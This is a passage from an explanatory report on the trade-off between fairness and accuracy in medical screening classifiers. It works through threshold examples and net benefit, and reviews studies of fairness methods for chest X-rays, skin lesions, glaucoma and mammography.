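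(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If healthy people have the same average score in both groups, and sick people do too, the left side is the same for both groups. The right side must then also be the same, so the groups must have equal prevalence. The only exception is a perfect classifier, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the division is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only when prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

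Both theorems are about conflicts between definitions of fairness, not about accuracy. They are relevant to accuracy only because good decisions depend on calibrated risks, as the rule for setting thresholds below shows. Equal prevalence does not guarantee equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all the conditions can hold when prevalence is equal, but they do so by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless for screening.

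### A worked example with equal prevalence

This example uses the same invented 100,000 women, 80,000 in group 1 and 20,000 in group 2, with cancer in 1% of each group. In both groups, the scores of healthy women follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of women with cancer have the same spread, but their mean is 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. The classifier therefore separates sick from healthy women less well in group 2, where its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 in group 1.

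A shared threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of healthy women in each group. In group 1, it is 0.72 standard deviations below the average score of women with cancer, so it catches 76% of them. In group 2, it is only 0.22 standard deviations below the average for women with cancer and catches 59% of them. The developer can equalize the two sensitivities by moving either group's threshold.

| | Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Sensitivity (group 1, group 2) | Cancers found (of 1,000) | False alarms | Plain accuracy |
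|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 1.28, 1.28 | 76%, 59% | 729 | 9,927 | 89.8% |
| Lower group 2's threshold | 1.28, 0.78 | 76%, 76% | 764 | 12,252 | 87.5% |
| Raise group 1's threshold | 1.78, 1.28 | 59%, 59% | 587 | 4,958 | 94.6% |

Lowering group 2's threshold finds about 35 more cancers and causes about 2,325 more false alarms, or about 66 for each additional cancer found. Raising group 1's threshold misses about 142 more cancers and helps nobody in group 2. Yet plain accuracy falls when group 2's threshold is lowered and rises by nearly 5 percentage points when group 1's is raised, because the false alarms avoided far outnumber the cancers missed. A developer who looked only at plain accuracy and the gap between the groups would conclude that raising group 1's threshold had made the classifier both fairer and better.

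Equalized odds would reduce accuracy even more, because it also requires equal false positive rates, which neither change in the table achieves. To keep those rates at 10% in both groups with equal sensitivity, the developer would have to make the scores in group 1 less accurate until the classifier found only 59% of that group's cancers. It would then miss the same 142 cancers without preventing any false alarms.

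The size of the gap also depends on the shared threshold. At a threshold of 3, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9, but only because the classifier now misses most cancers in both groups, finding 16% in group 1 and 7% in group 2. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that extreme thresholds can also shrink gaps in trained models by giving everyone the same label. The gap at a single threshold is therefore weak evidence that one model is fairer than another.

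### Weighing false alarms against missed cancers

Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold that takes the value of each outcome into account. Let B be the benefit of detecting a cancer in time and H the harm of a needless recall, measured in the same units. Flagging a woman whose risk is r brings an expected benefit of r × B and an expected harm of (1 − r) × H. The benefit is larger when

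r > H/(H + B)

If the benefit of a timely detection (B) is 57 times the harm of a needless recall (H), the classifier should flag everyone whose risk is above 1/58, or about 1.7%. Net benefit uses the same weights, because t/(1 − t) equals H/B at this risk threshold t. Each false alarm therefore counts against the score 1/57 as much as a detected cancer counts toward it. Plain accuracy weights H and B equally, which puts the threshold at 50%. In the worked example, that threshold would find only about 80 of the 1,000 cancers, nearly all of them in group 1.

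Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that if the scores are calibrated in every group, and H and B are the same for everyone, then the same risk threshold is best for every group. Forcing equal error rates moves at least one group away from that threshold. Their argument assumes that the recorded diagnoses are equally reliable in every group and that the clinic can follow up everyone it flags.

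The same score can mean different risks in different groups. In the worked example, a score of 1.28 means a risk of 1.7% in group 1 but 2.2% in group 2, where women with cancer have lower scores. A shared score threshold of 1.28 therefore fails to flag some women in group 2 who are at higher risk than some women it flags in group 1. Applying the 1.7% risk threshold to both groups lowers group 2's score threshold to 1.12 and raises its sensitivity from 59% to 65%. This finds 12 more cancers and adds about 600 false alarms, or about 50 per additional cancer, which is fewer than the 57 the developer has already agreed to accept.

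The change closes a third of the gap and slightly raises net benefit, from 553 to 555 cancers found per 100,000 women, after a deduction for false alarms. Plain accuracy falls from 89.8% to 89.2%, so anyone judging by accuracy would again have mistaken an improvement for a loss.

Closing the remaining 12 points means setting group 2's threshold at 0.78, which lowers net benefit to 548. Group 2 itself bears the loss. This last step finds 23 more of its cancers, but with 73 false alarms for each. The classifier would flag women in group 2 with a risk of 1.05%, hardly more than average, but not women in group 1 with a risk of 1.6%. Raising group 1's threshold instead would be far worse, with a net benefit of 499.

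These conclusions depend on H and B, which are value judgements. If detecting a cancer were worth about 1.7 times as much in group 2 as in group 1, a threshold of 0.78 would be best for group 2, and no overall benefit would be lost by making sensitivity equal. Longer waits for a diagnosis in group 2 could justify the extra weight, but poor access to biopsies could justify a lower weight. The sensitivity gap also depends on the general level of the risk threshold. A developer willing to accept 99 false alarms for each cancer would use a risk threshold of 1%. Sensitivity would then be 84% in group 1 and 77% in group 2, a gap of only 7 points.

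*Designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a principle of fairness in its own right, but even a crude score can be perfectly calibrated. In the worked example, the classifier has less information about women in group 2, so more of their cancers occur in women with low estimated risks. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a shared risk threshold can be a misleading notion of fairness when the model leaves out differences that matter.

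Developers mostly use net benefit to judge finished models, but they can also train models to maximise it. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smoothed version of net benefit that can be optimised during training. Standard training, by contrast, aims to make every predicted risk accurate, even those far from the threshold where the decision changes.

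### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal choices. A developer can draw it by plotting every available combination of model and thresholds, with each group's result on its own axis. If the current classifier lies inside the frontier, the developer can improve one group's result without worsening the other's, but once the classifier is on the frontier, any improvement for one group makes the other's result worse.

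Measured by net benefit, the shared threshold of 1.28 lies inside the frontier, because moving to a shared risk threshold helps group 2 without affecting group 1. If the clinic can recall as many women as it likes, it can use the best threshold for each group and doesn't have to choose between them. If capacity is limited, it does have to choose, because each woman recalled from one group takes a place that could have gone to a woman from the other.

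Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, measured this effect in lung cancer screening. Ordinary net benefit has a flaw when used to compare groups: a policy of screening nobody scores zero in every group, although the group with more cancer is worse off. They therefore count how healthy each group is to begin with:

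subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + (λ/n) × (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t))

Here λ is how much the treatment helps a patient the model correctly flags. The paper sets it at 0.20, its estimate of how much screening reduces lung cancer deaths. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the disease, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

One study built models from the records of 480,488 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and compared fifths of the population by deprivation. Without screening, the least deprived fifth scored 9,975 per 10,000 people and the most deprived scored 9,933. Scores improved in every fifth when scans were offered to everyone with a risk above 1.5%, who made up just under 5% of the cohort. The most deprived fifth gained the most, 5 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 42 to 38. When there were enough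 scanners, the policy with the greatest overall benefit was also the best one for the most deprived fifth.

The researchers then limited scans to 3% of people, which forced the planner to choose between the greatest benefit overall and the greatest benefit for the most deprived fifth. Along the frontier, the overall score varied by 0.8 per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With scans for 1% of people, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8. A small loss in the overall score therefore allowed a comparatively large gain for the most deprived. The rest of the population loses more than the drop in the overall score, because the gain for the most deprived offsets part of the loss. If the fifths were equal in size, the other four would lose about 2 per 10,000 on average under the 3% limit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that a health service could also pay for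 more scans and avoid the choice.

### When the recorded diagnoses are wrong

Accuracy usually means agreement with a recorded label. If the label is less reliable for one group, a fairer model can look less accurate even when it is better. The standard example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

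Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this difference would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A routine audit could easily have missed the problem, because the scores were well calibrated for costs in both Black and white patients.

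Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
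| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that selects the most Black patients is the least accurate of the three when judged by costs, but the most accurate when judged by illness, which the programme was meant to address. Fairness appeared to reduce accuracy because accuracy was measured against the wrong outcome. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

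A biopsy is a much better label for cancer than spending is for illness, so the bias in cancer screening is probably smaller. But a test set identifies only the cancers that somebody found. If women in group 2 are less likely to have a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram, the data will record some who have cancer as healthy. Flagging those women will count as a false alarm, and missing them will not count as an error. Both the measured accuracy and the measured gap between groups will then be wrong, and setting thresholds to equalise the recorded sensitivities may leave the true ones unequal. Solving this requires following up enough patients in each group, including those with negative results, to find out who had cancer, because changing the model cannot correct the labels.

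### When one group has too little data

The difficulty in the worked example arises entirely because women with cancer in group 2 have a lower average score. If better data raised that average from 1.5 to 2, the shared threshold would find 76% of cancers in both groups. The classifier would find the same 35 extra cancers in group 2 as before, but without the 2,325 extra false alarms. The developer would have to pay for data collection, but nobody would receive a worse classifier. The results of ALARM, the lung cancer model built on Chinese data, suggest that such gains are possible.

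More direct evidence comes from outside cancer. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on Stanford patients to predict who will still be taking opioids months after surgery. In 397,150 patients of the American veterans' health system, its AUROC was only 0.70. Retraining it on veterans' records raised the AUROC to 0.82 and improved it for most groups of patients.

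However, the retrained model still performed differently for patients who had and had not taken opioids before surgery, and for patients with different levels of other illness. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adding data about a minority, because retraining replaced one hospital's patients with a different and much larger population. Nor can more results from the same test provide information that the test does not capture. If dense tissue hides a tumour on a mammogram, training on more mammograms may teach a classifier to find fainter signs, but a woman whose tumour leaves no sign on the image will need another kind of scan.

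### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings or random starting points. Several may perform almost equally well overall but make different mistakes, so their performance gaps between groups can differ. This is known as model multiplicity. A developer who picks the fairest of these versions loses almost no accuracy. *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (2021) disputes the conventional view that fairness must reduce performance, and reports that a trained model can often be made fairer easily without such a loss.

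How much it helps to choose the fairest of several models depends on whether any of them has a small gap between groups. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tried a wide range of models for choosing people in a Kansas county to receive mental health outreach. All of them found a larger share of the white people in need than of other people in need, so choosing among them could not have removed the gap. Measured gaps are also unreliable for small groups, so the model with the smallest gap may have it only by chance.

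### Does the trade-off appear in practice?

Rodolfa and colleagues went on to study the effect of adjusting thresholds in four programmes: the mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for American teachers raising money for their classrooms. Each organisation could help only a fixed number of people or projects, for example 500 people in Kansas, so accuracy meant the share of those selected who were in need. The researchers used past data to set a separate threshold for each group to equalise sensitivity, then checked the results on later data.

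Before the adjustment, one group's sensitivity was 50% higher than the other's in Kansas, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador. The new thresholds greatly reduced the disparities. The share of correct selections changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

The result is similar in the worked example if the clinic can follow up only a fixed number of women. The shared threshold of 1.28 flags 10,656 women. Thresholds of 1.41 in group 1 and 0.91 in group 2 flag the same number and find 72% of cancers in each group. The number of cancers found falls from 729 to 724, and the share of flagged women who have cancer falls only slightly, from 6.84% to 6.79%. So the finding of Rodolfa and colleagues is not limited to social programmes, and it is likely to hold wherever a clinic has a fixed number of scans or appointments.

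However, a change in accuracy that is negligible in a social programme may matter in cancer screening. One percentage point is five of the 500 people selected in Kansas, but among 10,656 flagged women it is 107 cancers, about 15% of all those the classifier finds. Researchers would have to measure accuracy much more finely than to one percentage point before concluding that making a cancer screening classifier fairer doesn't reduce its accuracy.

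The total can also stay stable while one group loses detections. With the new thresholds, group 2 gains 27 detected cancers and group 1 loses 32. Rodolfa and colleagues judged each programme by its total, which is reasonable for an organisation that has to turn people away anyway. A clinic that could recall more women could find the extra cancers in group 2 without missing more in group 1.

Their programmes also reached only a small share of the people in need, whereas cancer screening is meant to find most people who have the disease. The first version of the paper, *Machine learning for public policy* (2020), warned that fairness may be harder to achieve where resources are less limited. A programme that selects only the highest-scoring people can usually find more people in need in every group by moving the thresholds slightly. A screening programme, however, has already flagged the obvious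 cases. To find more, it has to recall women with lower scores, most of whom are healthy.

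## What happens when medical classifiers are adjusted to be fairer?

Developers can try to narrow a gap between groups by changing how a model learns, its thresholds, or which cases a clinician decides. Early experiments on medical images found that retraining seldom helped the worse-served group and sometimes harmed everyone. Work from 2025 and 2026 reports smaller losses and suggests that developers should address many gaps between racial groups by changing the threshold instead of the model. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, with little from mammography.

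### Changing how a model learns

Standard training makes a model's average error on the training patients as small as possible. Let ℓᵢ be the loss for patient i, a number that grows as the predicted risk moves away from the recorded diagnosis. Training then minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓᵢ

Reweighting multiplies each patient's loss by a weight, which is usually larger for patients in smaller groups. In the invented screening population, group 1 is four times as large as group 2, so a developer could make the groups count equally by giving each woman in group 2 four times the weight. Showing the model images from group 2 more often has much the same effect, but neither method adds information about that group.

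A fairness penalty adds the gap between groups to the quantity being minimised:

(1/n) × Σ ℓᵢ + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, the weight placed on closing the gap. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, but a count of missed patients changes only in jumps, so developers usually measure the gap as a difference in average scores. A penalty for equalized odds compares the average score of sick patients in each group with that of all sick patients, and does the same for healthy patients. Lowering the scores of sick patients in the better-served group also reduces this penalty, so it can fall without anyone's results improving.

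GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, looks only at the group with the highest average loss. If L_g is the average loss in group g, it seeks the model that minimises

max over g of L_g

After each batch of training images, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses, so that the next adjustments favour them. This applies the highest-minimum rule during training, and reducing performance for the better-served group does not help satisfy that rule.

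In 2022, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared all these approaches on two large American collections. Increasing λ closed the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, but AUROC fell, the predicted risks became less accurate, and no group improved on any measure. GroupDRO and similar methods did no better for the worst-served group than simply balancing the data.

The same researchers asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding". Only 64% of the labels were right, and they were least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from wrong labels. *MEDFAIR* then tested fairness methods on a wider range of medical images and found none that was significantly better than standard training.

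### A well-tuned standard model

One reason for these results is that standard training can compete with fairness methods when it is well tuned. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time to search for the best settings for standard training and each of 13 methods. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned standard model. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) clearly affected the gaps, so when a study uses the same settings for every method, a fairness method may show an advantage that tuning would have removed.

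Two of the seven datasets were medical, and both involved telling malignant from benign skin conditions. HAM10000 has about 10,000 images, which the researchers divided by age. Fitzpatrick17k has about 17,000, which they divided by skin tone, lighter or darker. The table gives the AUROC for all patients, the AUROC for the worse-served group, and the gap between the two age or skin-tone groups.

| Method | HAM10000: all | Worse group | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: all | Worse group | Gap |
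|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| Resampling | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.035 | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.036 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.018 |
| GroupDRO | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.050 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.019 |
| Random image distortion | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.025 |

On HAM10000, the penalty narrowed the AUROC gap between age groups by 0.01, but it did so by lowering AUROC in both, by about 0.02 in the worse-served group and 0.03 in the other. On Fitzpatrick17k, the same penalty narrowed the gap by about as much with almost no loss of performance. GroupDRO also helped on one dataset and did harm on the other, so a result on one task does not reliably predict the result on another, even when both involve skin cancer.

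Tan and colleagues recommend random distortion, which alters the training images to make them more varied. It was not designed for fairness, but it was the only method that met their no-harm standard in every dataset. On HAM10000, though, it widened the gap between groups without changing the worse-served group's AUROC.

The other methods were less dependable than they first appeared. Developers normally choose a model using one set of patients, the validation set, and then check it on another, the test set. One method, DFR, seemed to help both groups in all seven datasets on the validation data, but helped both in only two datasets on the test data.

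### Gaps that arise at a shared threshold

Retraining may also have addressed the wrong problem. A classifier can miss more disease in one group because it ranks that group's patients less well, or because it ranks them equally well but gives them lower scores overall. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues investigated which is more common. They took 13 publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to each one for each disease, producing 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays. Each model used the same threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the positive images in the validation data.

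Two hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford, had recorded patients' race. None of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 clear X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Chance alone would produce gaps of about 4 and 3.

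Differences in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital, so the evidence that groups differed is stronger for false alarms than for missed disease. But in 60 of the Boston models, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity, about twice as many models as expected if the two were unrelated. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients. It detected 50% of the disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

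A difference of this kind can be much less harmful to correct. In the invented screening population, a shared threshold of 1.28 finds 76% of cancers in group 1 and flags 10% of healthy women. If the model ranks group 2 just as well but scores everyone in it 0.3 too low, the same threshold finds 66% of that group's cancers and flags 6% of its healthy women. Lowering the threshold for group 2 by 0.3 gives both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate, without changing the results for group 1. It finds 20 more cancers and causes about 850 more false alarms, or roughly 42 for each extra cancer, fewer than the 57 the developer was willing to accept. In the earlier version of the example, where the model ranked group 2 less well, no pair of thresholds could equalise both rates without making group 1 worse off.

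The correction does this little harm only if the disease is equally common in both groups. If one group has lower scores because fewer of its members are ill, as Bernhardt and colleagues suggested for some chest X-ray gaps, lowering its threshold would flag people at lower risk than some who are left unflagged in the other group. Developers have to check calibration in each group to know which situation applies.

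Retraining the encoders did not remove the differences. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and some on reports that didn't mention race or sex. Within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rates was 9.6 percentage points for encoders trained on balanced data, 9.2 for the public encoders, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder.

The researchers did not test new thresholds, and they warn that a difference too small to be significant may still exist. In Boston, the median AUROC difference between racial groups was 0.060, but a typical model needed a difference of more than 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for the number of models. The results for age were different from those for race. AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so changing thresholds would not be enough to serve older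 patients equally well.

### Lowering the threshold for rare diseases

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a change of threshold for chest X-ray findings that are rare in the training data. They trained one network in several ways on a Vietnamese collection, VinDr-CXR, and on the Boston collection. They then applied a new rule for choosing thresholds to the model trained with extra weight on rare findings in small groups. For each rare finding, the rule picks the threshold with the highest sensitivity in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of the flags are correct. The threshold is the same for every patient, so lowering it doesn't reduce detections in any group, but it can increase false alarms in all of them.

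The first three columns of figures below give the average share of rare findings missed, and the last gives the number of rare findings flagged per 100 X-rays.

| Data | Standard training | Reweighted, usual thresholds | Reweighted, new thresholds | Flags before and after the new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 67% | 47% | 27% | 4.9 → 38.9 |
| Boston | 86% | 87% | 74% | 6.4 → 19.3 |

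Reweighting helped in the Vietnamese data but not in the much larger Boston data. New thresholds reduced misses in both, and in Boston they lowered the highest miss rate among racial groups from 95% to 88%. GroupDRO with the usual thresholds missed 89% of rare findings in Boston, more than standard training did.

The extra detections came with many false alarms. Judging by the rates for each disease, the final VinDr-CXR model found about 47 of the 56 rare findings among 1,500 test images, against 18 with standard training. It also raised about 540 false flags, or 11 for each correct one. A less extreme rule, requiring 10% of flags to be correct, halved the number of flags and still missed only 31% of the rare findings. In Boston the same rule added fewer than one flag per 100 X-rays and cut the share missed from 87% to 81%. A hospital can therefore catch some additional cases with fairly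 few extra flags, and stop before there are too many for its radiologists to handle.

The Vietnamese figures for particular groups are much less certain. Each rare disease had 3 to 19 positive test images. 51% of the images had no usable record of the patient's sex, and 69% had no age. Pham and colleagues report a miss rate of 16% for the worse-served sex and 27% for everyone. The rate for the worse-served sex can be lower than the overall rate because the comparison by sex leaves out patients whose sex is unknown.

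### A penalty for the worst-served group

Newer penalties try to avoid the levelling down seen in 2022. The one proposed by Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, has three terms:

average loss + λ₁ × max(0, M₁) + λ₂ × max(0, M₂)

In each batch of 64 images, the algorithm finds the age, sex or race group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk score. M₁ is the highest score of any healthy patient in the batch minus the lowest score of a sick patient in that group. It is positive when the model ranks at least one of those sick patients below a healthy one. M₂ uses the group whose healthy patients have the highest predicted risk, and compares that group's highest-scoring healthy patient with the lowest-scoring sick patient in the batch. The calculation uses smooth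 versions of the highest and lowest scores, so patients near the extremes also count.

This fairness penalty pushes the scores of sick and healthy patients apart in the groups where they overlap most. Earlier penalties pulled the groups' average scores together, which a model can achieve by ranking all patients less accurately.

The researchers tested it on 3,300 retinal scans for glaucoma, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients, and on 82,282 Boston chest X-rays for three common conditions. They measured disparity as

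1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity ÷ highest sensitivity + lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate and the lowest and highest values are those of the groups. Zero means equalized odds. The table averages the results for age, race and sex over six training runs.

| | Standard training | GroupDRO | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma: disparity | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.226 |
| Glaucoma: AUROC | 0.845 | 0.834 | 0.839 |
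| Chest X-rays: disparity | 0.254 | 0.163 | 0.127 |
| Chest X-rays: AUROC | 0.749 | 0.741 | 0.742 |

Disparity fell by a third for glaucoma and by half for chest X-rays, while AUROC fell by less than 0.01. But disparity was measured as a ratio, and sensitivities of 80% and 64% give the same ratio as 60% and 48%. Kurian and colleagues do not report sensitivity for each group, so their results don't show whether the penalty raised sensitivity in the group where it was lower or reduced it in the group where it was higher.

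They also trained every method with the same learning rate and batch size, which Tan and colleagues warn against. All five rival fairness methods changed the training, and none used separate thresholds. Given what Lotfinia and colleagues found in the same Boston collection, separate thresholds might have removed much of the racial disparity without retraining.

### Ensembles for small groups

A developer who sets thresholds or penalties for a small group has to hold back some of its patients to check the result, which leaves fewer for training. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, avoid this by combining 21 classifiers. Each trains on a different part of the data and uses the remaining patients to set its fairness constraint, such as a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group. The ensemble flags a patient when most of the classifiers do. Because the classifiers share one large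 network and differ only in their final layers, the ensemble takes about as long to process an image as a single model.

Each member predicts both the disease and the patient's group. It then adds the weighted group prediction to the disease score, which has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. The clinic doesn't have to record the patient's group when it uses the model.

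Rystrøm and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if every member of an ensemble meets a minimum sensitivity in each group, so does the majority vote. This holds, for example, if every member finds more than half of the sick patients in each group and the members make their mistakes independently. Classifiers that share a network are unlikely to err independently, but in the experiments the 50% mark still separated ensembles that behaved well from those that did not.

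Small groups also need a margin of safety. To be confident of a sensitivity of k on new patients, the developer has to require

k + z × √(k(1 − k) × (1/m + 1/n))

on the validation data. Here m and n are the numbers of sick patients from the group in the validation and test sets, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 60 sick patients in each set, a promise of 70% sensitivity requires 84% in validation. The extra 14 points come at the price of more false alarms, so having little data makes a minimum standard expensive even when the model is good.

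The researchers compared methods by finding the highest plain accuracy each could reach at every minimum sensitivity from 50% to 100%, then averaging the results. The smallest group in their data had as few as 60 positive cases.

| Data | Standard training | Ensemble without constraints | OxEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | 51.3% | 57.0% | 67.7% |
| HAM10000, by age | 65.7% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

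On HAM10000, three-quarters of the improvement came from using an ensemble and the rest from the fairness constraints. The constraints mattered more on Fitzpatrick17k. For glaucoma, adding them to an ensemble reduced the gap in sensitivity between racial groups from 6 points to under 5 and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

OxEnsemble improved the trade-off between accuracy and a guaranteed minimum, but the resulting model was still wrong about roughly three patients in ten. Only about 14% of the images in the two skin datasets are malignant, so most of those errors must be false alarms.

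### Sending some cases to clinicians

If a model is unreliable for some patients, a hospital can ask a clinician to decide those cases. PecMan, the system described by Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, learns which cases to hand over. Its developers first train a shared network with extra weight on difficult patients and on groups whose losses are out of line with the rest. They then fit a separate final layer for each group. Finally, a gating network learns to choose, for each image, one or more of the group models, a clinician or a combination, and another network merges their answers. This last step minimises the same weighted loss, subject to a limit on the clinicians' workload:

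average share of the decision given to the AI models ≥ ε

Users don't have to enter the patient's group. On HAM10000, with half of the cases going to clinicians, the gate sent about 35% of all cases to the model for the patient's own sex and 15% to the model for the other sex. Sending cases to the wrong model did little damage, because each model also worked fairly well for the other sex.

Zhang and colleagues also compared PecMan with other methods on 5,152 mammograms, dividing the women into those aged 55 or under and those over 55. They measured AUROC at every split of cases between AI and clinicians, from all AI to all clinicians, and averaged the results. They also calculated a version of this average that includes a penalty for gaps between the two age groups.

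| Mammograms | Average AUROC | With deduction for gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| GroupDRO | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| LECODU (shares cases with clinicians, no fairness objective) | 0.921 | 0.886 |
| PecMan | 0.929 | 0.897 |

PecMan improved both measures, but LECODU, which was not designed to improve fairness, had already achieved about four-fifths of that improvement. GroupDRO did worse than standard training on both measures.

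The clinicians in this experiment were simulated. A computer randomly changed some of the correct answers, so that the "clinician" was right for 92% of the younger women and 98% of the older ones. Real readers find the task much harder. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of cancers. Their errors also aren't random, because a tumour hidden by dense tissue is difficult for both a person and a model to find. When both miss the same cancers, combining their answers helps much less than it does here. About half of the mammograms in the experiment showed cancer, far more than in a screening population. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a simplification and call for tests with real clinicians.

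### Moving to another hospital

A model that treats groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. *MEDFAIR* found that some methods that ranked above standard training on familiar data ranked below it on data from a new source. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a larger 2024 test by Yuzhe Yang and others, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which covered radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. In that test, models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets.

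A model can also seem to perform differently by race when its performance actually differs by hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their chest X-rays, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 models, but in none within either hospital. Three-quarters of the Black test patients came from Boston and three-quarters of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a model that worked better in one hospital seemed to work better for one race. A developer who retrained the model to correct the apparent racial gap would be addressing the wrong cause.

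Software outside the classifier can change the gaps too. Hospitals increasingly use AI to clean up images from low-dose X-rays or fast MRI scans. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, found that this clean-up hardly affected overall diagnostic performance but increased the gap between the sexes by a median of 24%. The gap started at only about 5 points, so the typical increase was about 1 point. Retraining the clean-up software with reweighting or an equalized-odds penalty did little to help.

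Resetting a threshold locally is easier than retraining a model. Kelly and colleagues had to reset thresholds at both London screening services within weeks. Setting a separate threshold for each group takes far more data. In the same study, they estimate that a reliable comparison needs at least 150 screen-detected cancers per group. At the detection rate in MASAI, about 6 per 1,000 women, a group that makes up 5% of those screened would reach that number only after nearly half a million women in total had been screened. Most services would have to share data and then separate the effect of the group from the effect of the hospital.

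Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis without using the patient's race. Lotter set a separate threshold for each chest X-ray view, which is recorded for every image.

### How large is the cost, and how certain?

The measured loss in AUROC ranges from zero to 0.06 or more. The penalty that Kurian and colleagues designed lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 on chest X-rays and glaucoma, but two of the rival methods they tested lowered it by 0.06 on glaucoma. The heaviest penalties in the 2022 chest X-ray experiments also caused large drops. The penalty in the comparison by Tan and colleagues caused no loss on Fitzpatrick17k but lowered AUROC by 0.03 on HAM10000, where a related penalty lowered it by 0.05. Changing only the thresholds does not change AUROC but increases false alarms, with up to an eightfold increase in flags in the Vietnamese data.

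A loss that looks negligible in AUROC can still matter in cancer screening. If a fairness penalty cut group 1's AUROC in the worked example by 0.007, the loss Kurian and colleagues measured on chest X-rays, sensitivity would fall from 76% to 74% at the same false positive rate. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the classifier would miss about 20 more. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many more cancers it would find in the worse-served group. Studies that report only AUROC and ratios omit that number.

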